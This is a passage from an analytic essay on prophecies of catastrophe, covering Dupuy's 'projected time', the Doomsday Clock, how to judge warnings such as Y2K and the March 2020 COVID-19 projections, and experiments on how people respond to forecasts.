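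#### Projected time

Dupuy's alternative is "projected time", in which the past and future form a loop. People expect a fixed future and react to it, and their reactions cause that same future.

His favourite example is French economic planning after the Second World War. The economist Roger Guesnerie described the planners' aim as an image of the future that was optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to make people bring it about. Suppose the planners announce that the economy will grow by 5%. Firms treat the figure as settled and invest for a growing market, and their investment produces the 5% growth.

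To explain how people can cause a future that is fixed, Dupuy separates two kinds of dependence that usually go together. The future depends *causally* on the present if present actions bring it about. It depends *counterfactually* if it would have been different had people acted differently.

| | Occurring time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| Do present actions cause the future? | yes | yes |
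| Would the future be different if people acted differently now? | yes | no |
| Would the past have been different if people acted differently now? | no | yes |

Shores has an example that makes the last row less mysterious. He is writing in Ankara, several hours from New York. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago. So where he was a second ago depends counterfactually on where he is now, but isn't caused by it. Forecasts can depend on later actions in the same way. If firms were going to invest less, planners who understood them would have foreseen it and published a different figure.

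The middle row is harder to accept. Shores asks how the future can depend causally on the present without depending on it counterfactually, since a different cause would normally have a different effect. Oedipus's fate worked this way, since he would have killed his father and married his mother whatever he and his parents did. But a flood or a war doesn't seem bound to happen whatever people do.

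Wheat farmers are in a similar situation. A farmer with one small field takes the price of wheat as given, since nothing she plants will noticeably change it. But all the farmers together determine the price, and if they all planted half as much, it would rise. Treating the future as fixed is reasonable for one person in a large crowd but a mistake for the crowd as a whole, and Dupuy is addressing all of humanity.

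### The prophet's fixed point

A prophet who wants to be right must announce a future that his listeners will help to produce, or at least not prevent, once they have heard it. Dupuy calls such a future an "endogenous fixed point" because it arises from the relation between the prophet and his audience and is not imposed from outside. The condition is the same as R(a) = a, applied to a whole picture of the future instead of a single probability. "The economy will grow by 5%" can meet this condition, but "Nineveh will fall" fails it. According to Dupuy, the challenge for a prophet of doom is to make a self-fulfilling prophecy out of a naturally self-defeating problem.

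Dupuy acknowledges that the traditional prophet uses a ruse. The prophet claims to read an already settled future, for example in the word of God, but he has actually worked out how his listeners will react and chosen a future that their reactions will bring about. The method works best if they don't know this, and when the announced future arrives, nobody has a reason to suspect him.

Such a prophet is honest about what will happen but lies about how he knows it. This matters most when several forecasts would be correct, as with the bank whose possible risks were 5%, 20% and 80%. The prophet then picks one outcome for everyone and hides that he had a choice.

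Dupuy prefers a democratic version in which a group, or its representatives, acts as its own prophet. Everyone agrees to treat a certain future as fixed while knowing that it depends on what they do. This removes the deception but may also remove some of the effect, because people who remember choosing their future can also remember that they could have chosen another.

### A future that contains the catastrophe and its avoidance

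Dupuy first tries inverting Guesnerie's description of planning. The doomsayer would offer an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them prevent it. He sees at once that this contradicts itself. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was not the future, and the outcome does not match the expectation that led to it.

Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". The announced future is then one in which people's vigilance prevents the catastrophe unless an accident defeats it. Dupuy writes ε for the very small probability of this accident. He argues that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* there is a probability ε that it will fail. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe, so people would have nothing to fear and would stop being vigilant.

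Dupuy took the idea from nuclear strategy. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought one of the main reasons deterrence worked was "the lurking fear that in some massive confrontation crisis it may fail". In *MAD Made World*, an Inference essay translated and adapted from French, the fixed future contains both a nuclear war and its absence. The war's presence in that future gives deterrence a chance of working, but the rivals are not bound to destroy each other, since the future also contains the war's absence.

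Readers of Dupuy disagree about what is fixed. An essay in The Philosophical Salon treats the catastrophe as the fixed point, which people can postpone indefinitely. Dupuy rules this out in his 2005 paper, because people who could see the catastrophe coming would prevent it. He requires the fixed point to combine the catastrophe and its avoidance.

#### Near misses

Dupuy's best illustration of this combination is the near miss. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, said that the world came within inches of nuclear war twenty or thirty times. Asked whether deterrence had prevented it, he replied, "We lucked out." Dupuy thinks McNamara may have dismissed deterrence too quickly, because the repeated near misses may have protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent. He concludes from the Cold War that people should stay neither too close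 to the abyss nor too far from it.

He gives the example of his daughter, who flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the plane on the same daily service disappeared at sea. He was still shaken years later, and he asks whether he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a week, a month or a year before the crash. Planes land safely every day without anyone calling it a near miss. In a near miss, he says, the catastrophe does not happen, but the image of it is close to mind.

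Dupuy's story is persuasive about fear, but branching time explains his reaction at least as well as a fixed future does. He was shaken because his daughter could easily have booked the next day's flight, and a branch on which she did so seems very close to the actual one.

The Cold War also cannot show that near misses made people safer. Dupuy himself says that no historical data can settle whether deterrence worked. Twenty near misses may make one general more cautious and persuade another that the system will always work.

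#### Slow catastrophes and missed dates

The clause about an accident suits nuclear war, which one error could start. Dupuy wants it to suit climate change too, but Gillouard objects that it does not. Global warming results from countless everyday activities that work as intended, so there is no single mistake that people could postpone by staying alert.

Prophecies that name a date raise another problem, because they seem wrong if the date passes quietly. Shores reconstructs such a prophecy in the future perfect tense as, "By a certain date, the catastrophe will necessarily have happened." Dupuy avoids the problem by letting the truth of claims about necessity depend on when someone makes them. On his account, the statement was true when the prophet made it and becomes false when the date arrives without a catastrophe.

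That may be consistent, but a listener like the carpenter wants a prophecy to tell him whether there will be a flood. Shores also argues that if people set a new date whenever one passes without catastrophe, they will end up with a record of predicted futures that differ from the actual one, and that this record looks very much like a tree of branches. He asks, too, why people who fully accept projected time shouldn't announce a good future and bring it about, as the French planners did. Dupuy would presumably answer, as Jaspers did, that people who are sure of peace grow careless.

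### The weight that is not a probability

In 2005 Dupuy called ε a probability, though he said it behaved like the probabilities in quantum mechanics. By 2020 he denied that it was a probability. He argued that probabilities apply to alternatives joined by "or", such as war or no war, whereas a necessary future has no alternatives and contains both the catastrophe *and* its avoidance. He therefore speaks of the "weight" of the catastrophe, which should be as small as possible, and vanishingly small for a worldwide nuclear war. In 2023 he wrote of an outcome's degree of "future necessity" for the same reason.

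People can have degrees of belief about outcomes that are already fixed. Someone who hasn't heard the result of yesterday's election can think it 70% likely that Smith won. In the same way, a person who believes that the future is fixed can still ask how strongly to expect a war this year, and she needs some answer if she is deciding whether to build a shelter. Quantum mechanics doesn't support Dupuy here, since physicists use superpositions to calculate the probabilities of what they will observe. In the 2020 article he declines to take the comparison further, saying that it would raise too many problems.

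Dupuy has other reasons for distrusting probabilities of catastrophe. He argues that ecosystems can collapse suddenly when they cross a threshold, that small disturbances can grow and send technical systems in unforeseeable directions, and that nobody can predict future discoveries. He thinks more research could not remove this uncertainty. These are good reasons to treat any stated figure as rough. But Dupuy also says the weight of the catastrophe should be as small as possible, so he needs a way to tell a smaller weight from a larger one.

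The small weight causes a further difficulty, which is easiest to see if the weight is treated as a probability after all. Suppose the risk of war is 30% when everyone feels safe, and a forecaster announces a risk of 0.1%. Her forecast is correct only if it makes people so careful that the risk falls to 0.1%. If small changes in the announced figure have only small effects, a forecast close enough to zero will leave the risk near 30% and so be wrong. Dupuy therefore needs people's response to jump between a forecast of no risk and a forecast of the slightest risk, and he acknowledges a jump when he says that his formula fails for ε = 0. But he argued against branching time on the grounds that people ignore dangers they see as merely possible, and they could easily see a one-in-a-thousand danger that way.

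He could reply that people will react to the catastrophe because it is part of their future, whatever its weight. The announcement then has to frighten people as if the catastrophe were certain, while being true because the catastrophe is very unlikely. Listeners may relax if they focus on the small weight, or expect the catastrophe far more strongly than the prophet does if they focus on its inevitability.

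Gillouard doubts that the combination differs from a choice between branches. People who hear that the catastrophe is inevitable, but that they can put it off forever, will again imagine two futures, one in which it strikes and one in which it never does. Dupuy blamed this plurality of futures for the weakness of Jonas's approach. Gillouard reports a similar criticism from the philosopher Pierre-Henri Castel, who finds the reasoning sophisticated but unconvincing and thinks it mainly makes people reflect on how uncertain the supposed inevitability is.

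Dupuy takes a more modest model from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*. Three seers predict crimes, and when they disagree, the police receive the majority's prediction with the dissenting one attached. He says a prophecy of doom should likewise announce that people will avoid the catastrophe, while leaving the catastrophe faintly visible. This is easier to defend than a prophecy of inevitable catastrophe, but also much closer to an ordinary forecast that a disaster is unlikely but possible.

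### Against the theorists of collapse

The French movement *collapsologie* holds that industrial civilisation is heading for collapse. One of its leading figures, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030. He thought people could change the path to it only slightly.

In his 2020 article, Dupuy attacks the collapse theorists, though many readers would take him for an ally. He thinks that their cause is just and that nobody can rule out a collapse. But he objects that they announce a fate that doesn't depend on what people do, and forget that their announcement affects what people do. He says they have real influence on public opinion but add to the panic because they haven't thought about how to use it. He quotes Jaspers to argue that both they and cheerful optimists make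 catastrophe more likely by giving people no reason to act. This passivity helps make the collapse theorists' forecast come true, but makes the optimists' forecast less likely to.

Dupuy also resents being credited with the view, which he calls absurd, that treating a catastrophe as certain gives people the best chance of avoiding it. He distinguishes a certain event, which someone knows will happen, from a necessary one, which cannot fail to happen. The misreading is understandable, since the subtitle of his 2002 book translates as "when the impossible is certain". Defilippi (2021), in *L’Horloge de la fin du monde*, also quotes the book as saying that we must make the catastrophe inescapable.

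The distinction is real, but it seems unlikely to change an audience's reaction. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. The powers did not make these cuts, yet the decade passed without a nuclear war. Dupuy comments that Snow should have written "mathematical necessity", but readers in 1960 would have expected a war by 1970 with either wording.

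Certainty also may not always make people give up. Gillouard points to the philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that modern civilisation would collapse and went on working against oppression until she died. But she had strong moral commitments, and the same prediction might discourage someone still wondering whether to get involved.

### Consistent and useful

According to Shores, Dupuy's answer to anyone who objects that the future isn't really fixed is that a metaphysics only has to be consistent and useful for the problem at hand, not true. He compares metaphysics to geometry. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that scientists might choose a non-Euclidean geometry over Euclid's because it was more convenient, even though it was no truer.

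This answers the objection about truth but makes the other objections more important. If consistency is required, Dupuy has to explain how people can prevent an inevitable catastrophe. His explanations become less alarming as they become more consistent, as in "We will avoid it, barring an accident."

The comparison with geometry is also weaker than it looks. A physicist can calculate with whichever geometry suits her without believing that space has it. Dupuy started from the complaint that people don't believe in the catastrophe, so he needs them to believe in a fixed future. It is hard to believe something you know you adopted for its good effects.

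Dupuy's parables and historical examples don't show whether thinking in projected time is useful, because they don't compare people who think that way with people who don't. He concedes that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". Pelopidas criticised him for never translating it into politics. In Shores's account of the criticism, people who see how hard the idea is to put into practice may simply hope for good luck.

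Shores adds that people have to share an image of the future before they can coordinate around it, and that some of them profit from the present course. He retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's story of five wealthy men who asked him about the future of technology but soon began asking about their bunkers. They spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society had collapsed and money was worthless. The men already took the catastrophe seriously, but they were planning to escape it, so a more vivid belief in it might have led them to build better bunkers.

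### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is probably the most familiar attempt to frighten the public into preventing a catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in Chicago in 1945 with the help of scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, put the clock on its cover in June 1947. Midnight stood for destruction in a global nuclear war. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight mainly because it looked right. The magazine later began publishing its reasons for moving them. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and at seventeen minutes in 1991, after a treaty to cut strategic weapons. The scientists have explicitly taken climate change into account since 2007, and in January 2020 they moved the hands to 100 seconds to midnight.

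Defilippi argues that the Doomsday Clock is a successful example of enlightened doomsaying because it turns a mass of technical dangers into something people can feel, uses fear to support reasoned judgement, and prompts people to look at the present from the end of the world. Eugene Rabinowitch, co-founder of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, openly called this method "scare propaganda" and wanted to "frighten men into rationality".

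This openness and the published reasoning make the clock more honest than the prophet's ruse. But its setting is neither a probability nor a date, so only the end of civilisation could show it was wrong. This protects the scientists from becoming false prophets like Jonah, but it also prevents readers from checking whether 100 seconds was too alarming or not alarming enough.

The clock fits Dupuy's theory of time less well than Defilippi suggests. Its hands can move backwards, and one of the magazine's slogans was "Turn Back the Clock". Defilippi takes this as a reminder that people can keep midnight away if they constantly think of it as inevitable. Most readers probably conclude more simply that midnight is avoidable, as they would from an ordinary warning in branching time.

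Defilippi uses "successful" to describe the clock's design and its many imitators, and he leaves the study of its cultural and media impact to others. He warns that governments could use the same fear to justify giving up individual freedoms for the sake of survival.

### Whether conditional warnings could do the same work

Dupuy himself gives an example of a warning that needs no special theory of time. Bison Futé, the French traffic information service, tells drivers how bad the roads will be if they don't change their plans. Dupuy sees no logical problem with this, because the service describes what *would* happen and does not claim to be a prophet.

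Jonah could have announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days unless its people repented. He would have been right when they repented and God spared them, and he would have had no reason to run away. A forecaster can give this kind of conditional warning without deceiving anyone, and people learn from it what to do, which they don't from a bare announcement of doom.

Conditional warnings can still be wrong. Snow's was, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons and the decade passed without a nuclear war. But it is clear how to correct such a warning. Snow could have said that war was likely if the powers did not disarm, and his readers could have argued with him about how likely it was.

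Conditional forecasts also deal with a problem Dupuy raises about climate change. When he wrote, forecasts of warming by the end of the century ranged from two to six degrees, and he noted that half of this uncertainty came from not knowing what people would do about their emissions. He thought it absurd to put off acting because nobody knew how people would act. Separate forecasts for each emissions scenario remove that half of the uncertainty.

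Dupuy would reply that people have heard conditional warnings about the climate for decades and have not done enough. That is true, but powerful interests and the cost of acting could explain the inadequate response even if everyone believed the warnings. Los Angeles drivers, by contrast, cancelled trips in 2011 after hearing warnings of traffic jams, without adopting a new view of time. But staying home for a weekend is much easier than giving up fossil fuels, so neither case shows how much the wording of a warning matters.

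A conditional warning can also keep the part of Dupuy's proposal meant to prevent complacency, without describing the catastrophe as both inevitable and avoidable. For example, a forecaster can say that the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act. The 2% is the chance of an accident even after everyone has done their best.

She may lack Noah's power to make people feel the danger, but that power came from his sackcloth, ashes and mourning, none of which requires the future to be fixed. He could have worn the same clothes and mourned the people who would drown if nobody built an ark.

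## Judging a warning when the catastrophe does not come

Suppose engineers warn a town about its levee, the town spends heavily on sandbags, and the spring passes without a flood. The sandbags may have kept the water out. The levee may have been sound all along, in which case the engineers were wrong. Or the levee may have been weak and the sandbags useless, but the river stayed low. Residents can't tell which from the dry streets alone. Jonas thought it unjust to mock an alarmist whose disaster never comes, but the town still has to decide whether to believe its engineers next year.

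When a predicted catastrophe does not come, people often conclude that the warning was a false alarm. Under the preparedness paradox, the better people prepare for a disaster, the more exaggerated the danger looks afterwards. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a version in which the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give her afterwards. One critic of his work had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok answers that the disaster did not happen partly because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone.

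### How much a quiet outcome tells

Suppose people think a threat is 50% likely to be real. If it is real, it will certainly cause a disaster unless they take precautions, which avert the disaster 90% of the time. If it is not real, nothing will happen whatever they do. They take the precautions and nothing happens.

If 100 of 200 threats like this are real, and precautions avert 90 of the real ones, then 190 threats pass without a catastrophe. Of those 190, 90 were real and 100 were not. When no catastrophe comes, the chance that the threat was real is therefore 90/190, or about 47%, which is less than three percentage points below the initial 50%.

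The size of the drop depends on how well the precautions work:

| Share of real disasters that precautions avert | Chance that the threat was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 49.7% |

If the precautions are useless, a quiet outcome proves that the threat was false. If they are nearly perfect, it proves almost nothing.

If a real threat causes a disaster only 80% of the time when people ignore it, 20 of the 100 real threats would come to nothing by luck, even without precautions. Precautions avert 72 of the other 80, and 8 end in disaster. Of the 192 cases without a disaster, 100 are false alarms (52%), 72 are disasters averted by precautions (38%) and 20 are luck (10%).

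People can learn far more from a neighbouring town that did nothing. Suppose a second town faces the same threat, ignores the warning and also escapes. If the threat was real and the two towns' luck was independent, the second town had only a 20% chance of escaping. Its escape therefore cuts the chance that the threat was real from 48% to about 16%. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the law professor Saul Levmore (2026) recommends comparing neighbouring jurisdictions in this way, but warns that they can affect each other. For example, if one city hires more police, its criminals may move to a neighbouring one.

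Outcomes across many prepared places can also be informative. If twenty towns each rely on precautions that work 90% of the time, the chance that all twenty escape a real threat is only 12%. A quiet year in all of them lowers a 50% belief that the threat is real to about 11%.

### The year-2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s newspapers carried warnings of power cuts, lost bank records and planes failing in flight. Organisations around the world spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

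Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the Y2K bug, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the repairs prevented serious failures. His best evidence comes from tests in which organisations set their clocks forward. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. These tests show what some unrepaired systems would have done, so this evidence doesn't depend on what happened on the actual date.

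The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers for the Year 2000 bug. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those would have gone wrong, but a failure in any one of them would have forced Kraft to stop a production line.

The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. He relies on organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a few months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many schools and small businesses that had made no repairs. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur that year, but nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999.

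Italy is a weaker comparison than Quiggin suggests, because it did quite a lot to prepare for Y2K. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 showing that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, adds that countries that started late could use tools and experience from those that had started early. Some turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

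Quiggin replies that quick, cheap repairs don't fit the original warning that people had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't borrow other countries' work too, if that was enough. Perhaps it could have, but somebody had to develop the tools first.

The most apocalyptic Y2K forecasts depended on failures of the chips built into machines such as lifts and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last three months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. This is direct evidence that much of the predicted danger did not exist, and it was available before anyone knew the outcome.

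In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), Robin Guenier favoured luck as the explanation for why unprepared organisations escaped. He ran Taskforce 2000, a British body that had campaigned for repairs, and he compared these organisations to a man without fire insurance whose house doesn't burn down. Luck explains one house's escape much better than it explains a whole country's. If a hundred unprepared firms each had an independent 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance that all of them escaped would be about 1 in 38,000. Guenier also found it hard to believe that every repair project in the developed world had succeeded, and he accepted that the threat may have been smaller than it seemed.

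Some failures did occur, and organisations had little reason to publicise them. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. One of the worst failures was in Britain, where a laboratory computer system miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing.

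The evidence suggests that the warning was partly right. Faulty dates endangered some systems, and repairs prevented some costly failures. The forecast that society would break down was false, because few chips failed and systems depended on one another less than people had feared. Thomas accepts that some people exaggerated the threat. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed vigorous repair, but he would have fixed other systems only after faults appeared.

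It is still unclear how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's 17-page official account of the programme did not compare costs and benefits. In a later post, *Y2K*, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind after 25 years.

A warning can also be reasonable when issued and still turn out to be false. The Senate committee thought the evidence of 1998 and early 1999 justified the spending. Quiggin thinks the evidence against it was decisive by the middle of 1999. Both could be right, in which case the mistake was to keep spending after the evidence changed.

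### The COVID-19 projections of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, gave these figures for an epidemic in which governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. They called this unlikely, and they published other figures for Britain alongside it:

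| Response | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None, by government or public | 510,000 |
| People with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s keep their distance, for a few months | about 250,000 |
| The whole population keeps its distance whenever cases rise, with other measures | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years, depending on the measures and when they start |

The British government sharply tightened its policy on the day the projections came out, as BusinessLive's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported. Nine days later Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, according to an article quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020). The earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no response, while the new one assumed that restrictions would continue,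 so anyone who had missed these conditions could mistake the change for a retreat. The smaller figure proved too low, as Britain's official death toll passed 20,000 a month later.

Covid-19 killed more than one million Americans, as Conversable Economist's *prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) notes. This happened despite restrictions and later vaccines, so the warning about the virus itself was not a false alarm. But the death toll can't show whether 2.2 million deaths was the right projection for a country that took no action, because the United States took extensive measures.

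Researchers can still check the assumptions behind the larger figures. Ferguson and colleagues expected 81% of the population to catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected to die. In a country of about 65 million people, that comes to roughly 470,000 deaths, close to the result of their detailed simulation. Researchers can estimate the death rate among infected people even if every country acts to slow the virus. The team's range for that rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which gives 210,000 to 740,000 deaths by the same calculation.

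Other researchers later reran the Imperial model with the data available in March 2020. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well if it had assumed that each infected person initially passed the virus to about 3.5 others. The Imperial team had assumed 2.4 and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6, so it had probably underestimated how fast the virus spread. The physicist Graeme Ackland (2020), in *Covid-19*, called the model "remarkably accurate" with hindsight. This praise is generous, because the good match required a value chosen after the event. The match also tests the model only for a country that responded to the epidemic.

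It is hard to say how many lives government restrictions saved, because many people would have stayed at home without orders, as Ferguson and colleagues said in their report. Comparing countries with strict and loose rules helps, but people in the looser countries had heard the same warnings. Luck also played some part, since the team expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months and Britain began vaccinating people in less than nine.

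### Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow warned in 1960 that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries restricted them. His warning is harder to judge because it concerned the whole world, which left nothing to compare it with. If countries failed to meet his condition, the decade without such an explosion shows that he was wrong to call it certain, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the danger was high. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought the chance of an explosion during the decade was equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. After a decade without one, she should put a probability of 60% on the 10% figure, 33% on the 50% figure and 7% on the 90% figure, so the outcome counts heavily against a risk of 90% but hardly at all against one of 50%.

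In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones, but the treaty left their weapons in place and the arms race continued. Snow's defenders could argue that the treaty met his condition, but that argument reinterprets his warning to fit what happened. To credit the warning itself, a historian would have to find decisions that leaders made because of warnings like Snow's, and show that those decisions made an explosion less likely.

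The best evidence about luck comes from accidents and false alarms. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither caused a nuclear explosion, though one had completed several of its arming steps. In such cases, investigators can ask how many safeguards were still working. The fewer there were, the more the escape was due to luck rather than design.

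Robert McNamara counted twenty or thirty close calls with nuclear war, over a longer period than Snow's decade. As a rough calculation, if each of twenty close calls had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving them all was 36%, so survival would not have been very surprising. If each had a 20% chance, the chance of surviving them all was about 1%. Survival therefore suggests that the typical close call had less than a 20% chance of ending in war, but luck may still have played a large part.

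### Incentives to warn and to stay silent

If the public can't tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one, officials may decide that prevention isn't worth the effort. Tabarrok writes that people blame the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg but would have given him little credit for avoiding it. They do notice when a precaution delays a ship or closes a school. Tabarrok concludes that politicians gain more from dealing with emergencies than from avoiding them. He cites Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, which found that officials had planned to deal with the impact of a disease rather than prevent its spread.

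There is some evidence that American voters reward the governing party for relief after a disaster but not for prevention, even though prevention greatly reduces later damage. Andrew Healy found this by comparing voting results with spending on natural disasters, according to Econlib's summary. Politicians spent about fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention.

Levmore calls Tabarrok's argument plausible and ingenious but doubts that the problem it describes usually leads to too few precautions. A politician whose country is unprepared when disaster strikes may lose her career. Short terms in office may be enough to explain why some politicians neglect distant dangers. A warning that doesn't come true also doesn't always harm the person who gave it. A student who studies hard because her teacher predicted she would fail may be grateful to the teacher when she passes, since she has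 learned something.

Precautions can also make a warning look wiser than it was. In Levmore's example, a politician warns of an enemy attack and builds up the army. The enemy feels threatened and arms too, and voters then credit the politician with foreseeing a danger she helped create.

The incentives around the year-2000 bug favoured doing too much. Quiggin points out that a manager who proposed waiting for faults to appear would get little thanks for saving money, and would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if something failed. A manager who proposed checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong she could say the checks had worked. Some businesses also profited from the alarm. Thomas recalls suppliers who made customers buy upgrades by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock.

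The difference from pandemics may be that everyone knew when computers would fail, if they failed at all, so managers expected to face the consequences personally. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will start, and an official who cuts the budget for masks will probably have left office by then. *Damned if you do, damned if you don't* (2025) reports that France became one of the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic and then stopped its efforts. The article says existing research doesn't explain why.

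Advocates have reasons to overstate a danger. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the site Unfolding Atlas, observes that climate scientists tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. It attributes this to a fear that a forecast that allowed for countermeasures would weaken the pressure to take them. Levmore likewise thinks that an unconditional prediction of doom is more likely to make people act than a conditional one, but that a forecaster who makes too many will seem to be raising false alarms.

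None of these motives shows whether a particular warning is true. A consultant who profits from repairs may have found a real fault, and an official who wants to save money may be right that there is no fault.

### What to record beforehand

A forecaster who wants people to judge her fairly can start by publishing separate probabilities for what happens if people respond and if they don't, as the Unfolding Atlas essay recommends. Ferguson and colleagues did something similar when they estimated deaths for each case. She should also define the response precisely enough that strangers could later agree on whether it happened. For example, she could write "unless the nuclear powers halve their warheads by 1965" rather than "unless they restrict nuclear weapons."

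One weakness of such two-step predictions, according to Levmore, is that they are hard to disprove. Once people have acted, a forecaster who made up her estimate of what would happen without a response is as safe from criticism as one who worked it out carefully. A forecaster can reduce this problem by also making claims that others can test whatever people do.

Some of these claims can be about the causes of the danger. A forecaster in 1998 could have said she expected at least 2% of built-in chips to fail, and that she would withdraw most of her warning if tests found fewer than 0.1%. The tests of late 1999 would then have settled the matter before the deadline. Gartner's prediction that 35% of failures would come in 1999 could have been a similar early check if the firm had said how many failures it expected.

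A forecaster can also name the places she expects to prepare least and say what she expects to happen there. Taskforce 2000 came close to doing this in November 1999, when it advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The quiet January that followed counts against that advice, and would count against it more clearly if the organisation had said which failures it expected and how many.

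The record should also state how well the precautions ought to work and how much harm to expect even if they do. If repairs are supposed to fix 90% of faults in a thousand vulnerable firms, about a hundred firms should still have trouble. Someone independent then has to check that people took the precautions. Stuart Umpleby describes how a manager with ten systems to repair might report six as "done" after merely signing a contract for the work. Without a check, people may credit a low level of harm to repairs that nobody made.

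Levmore notes that the cleanest test of a forecaster's skill would be to keep her predictions secret, so that nobody could react to them. But people could die if a warning of catastrophe were kept secret. A compromise is to publish the warning but seal a second estimate, of the risk that will remain once people have responded, so that it can't reassure anyone into doing less. A flood service that did this for hundreds of rivers could later check how well calibrated its sealed estimates were, though a single catastrophe would again provide only one case.

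Finally, the government can commission an independent evaluation, and set aside money for it, before the outcome is known. This is easier to arrange in advance, because people who have backed an expensive programme are reluctant to find out afterwards that it was unnecessary. Ackland remarks that scientists often publish predictions to great fanfare, while later checks seldom get as much attention. Quiggin wants governments to give someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against candidates for sainthood.

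## Experiments on how people and AI models respond to predicted danger

Because nobody can run the same catastrophe with and without a public forecast, researchers show different forecasts and warnings to randomly chosen groups and compare what each group does. This measures part of the response function. For a forecast to change the risk, people have to believe it, they have to support different policies or behave differently as a result, and those responses have to make the danger larger or smaller. Most experiments cover only the first one or two of these steps.

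Companies train AI models on huge amounts of text, including forecasts of AI catastrophe and other predictions of what AI will do. Some researchers suspect that this text makes the models behave as predicted.

### Election forecasts and turnout

After losing the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton said people had apologised to her for not voting because they thought she didn't need their votes. Published forecasts had given her a 70% to 99% chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether such forecasts make people less likely to vote. Their experiments were mainly about whether people vote at all, whereas Simon's election model was about each candidate's share of the vote.

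In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who did not. Some read the first candidate's expected share of the vote, some read the candidate's chance of winning, and some read both. The two kinds of figure described the same polls, so that an expected 55% of the vote, for example, corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People then gave their own estimates:

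| What people read | Share of the vote they expected | Chance of winning they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read the probability expected a much bigger victory, but they didn't adopt the probability they read. Their average answer was 70%, just over halfway from even odds to the announced 87%. They behaved a little like the half-believing banks in the earlier example. Confusion explains some of this gap, since 38% of all participants gave the same number for the share of the vote and the chance of winning.

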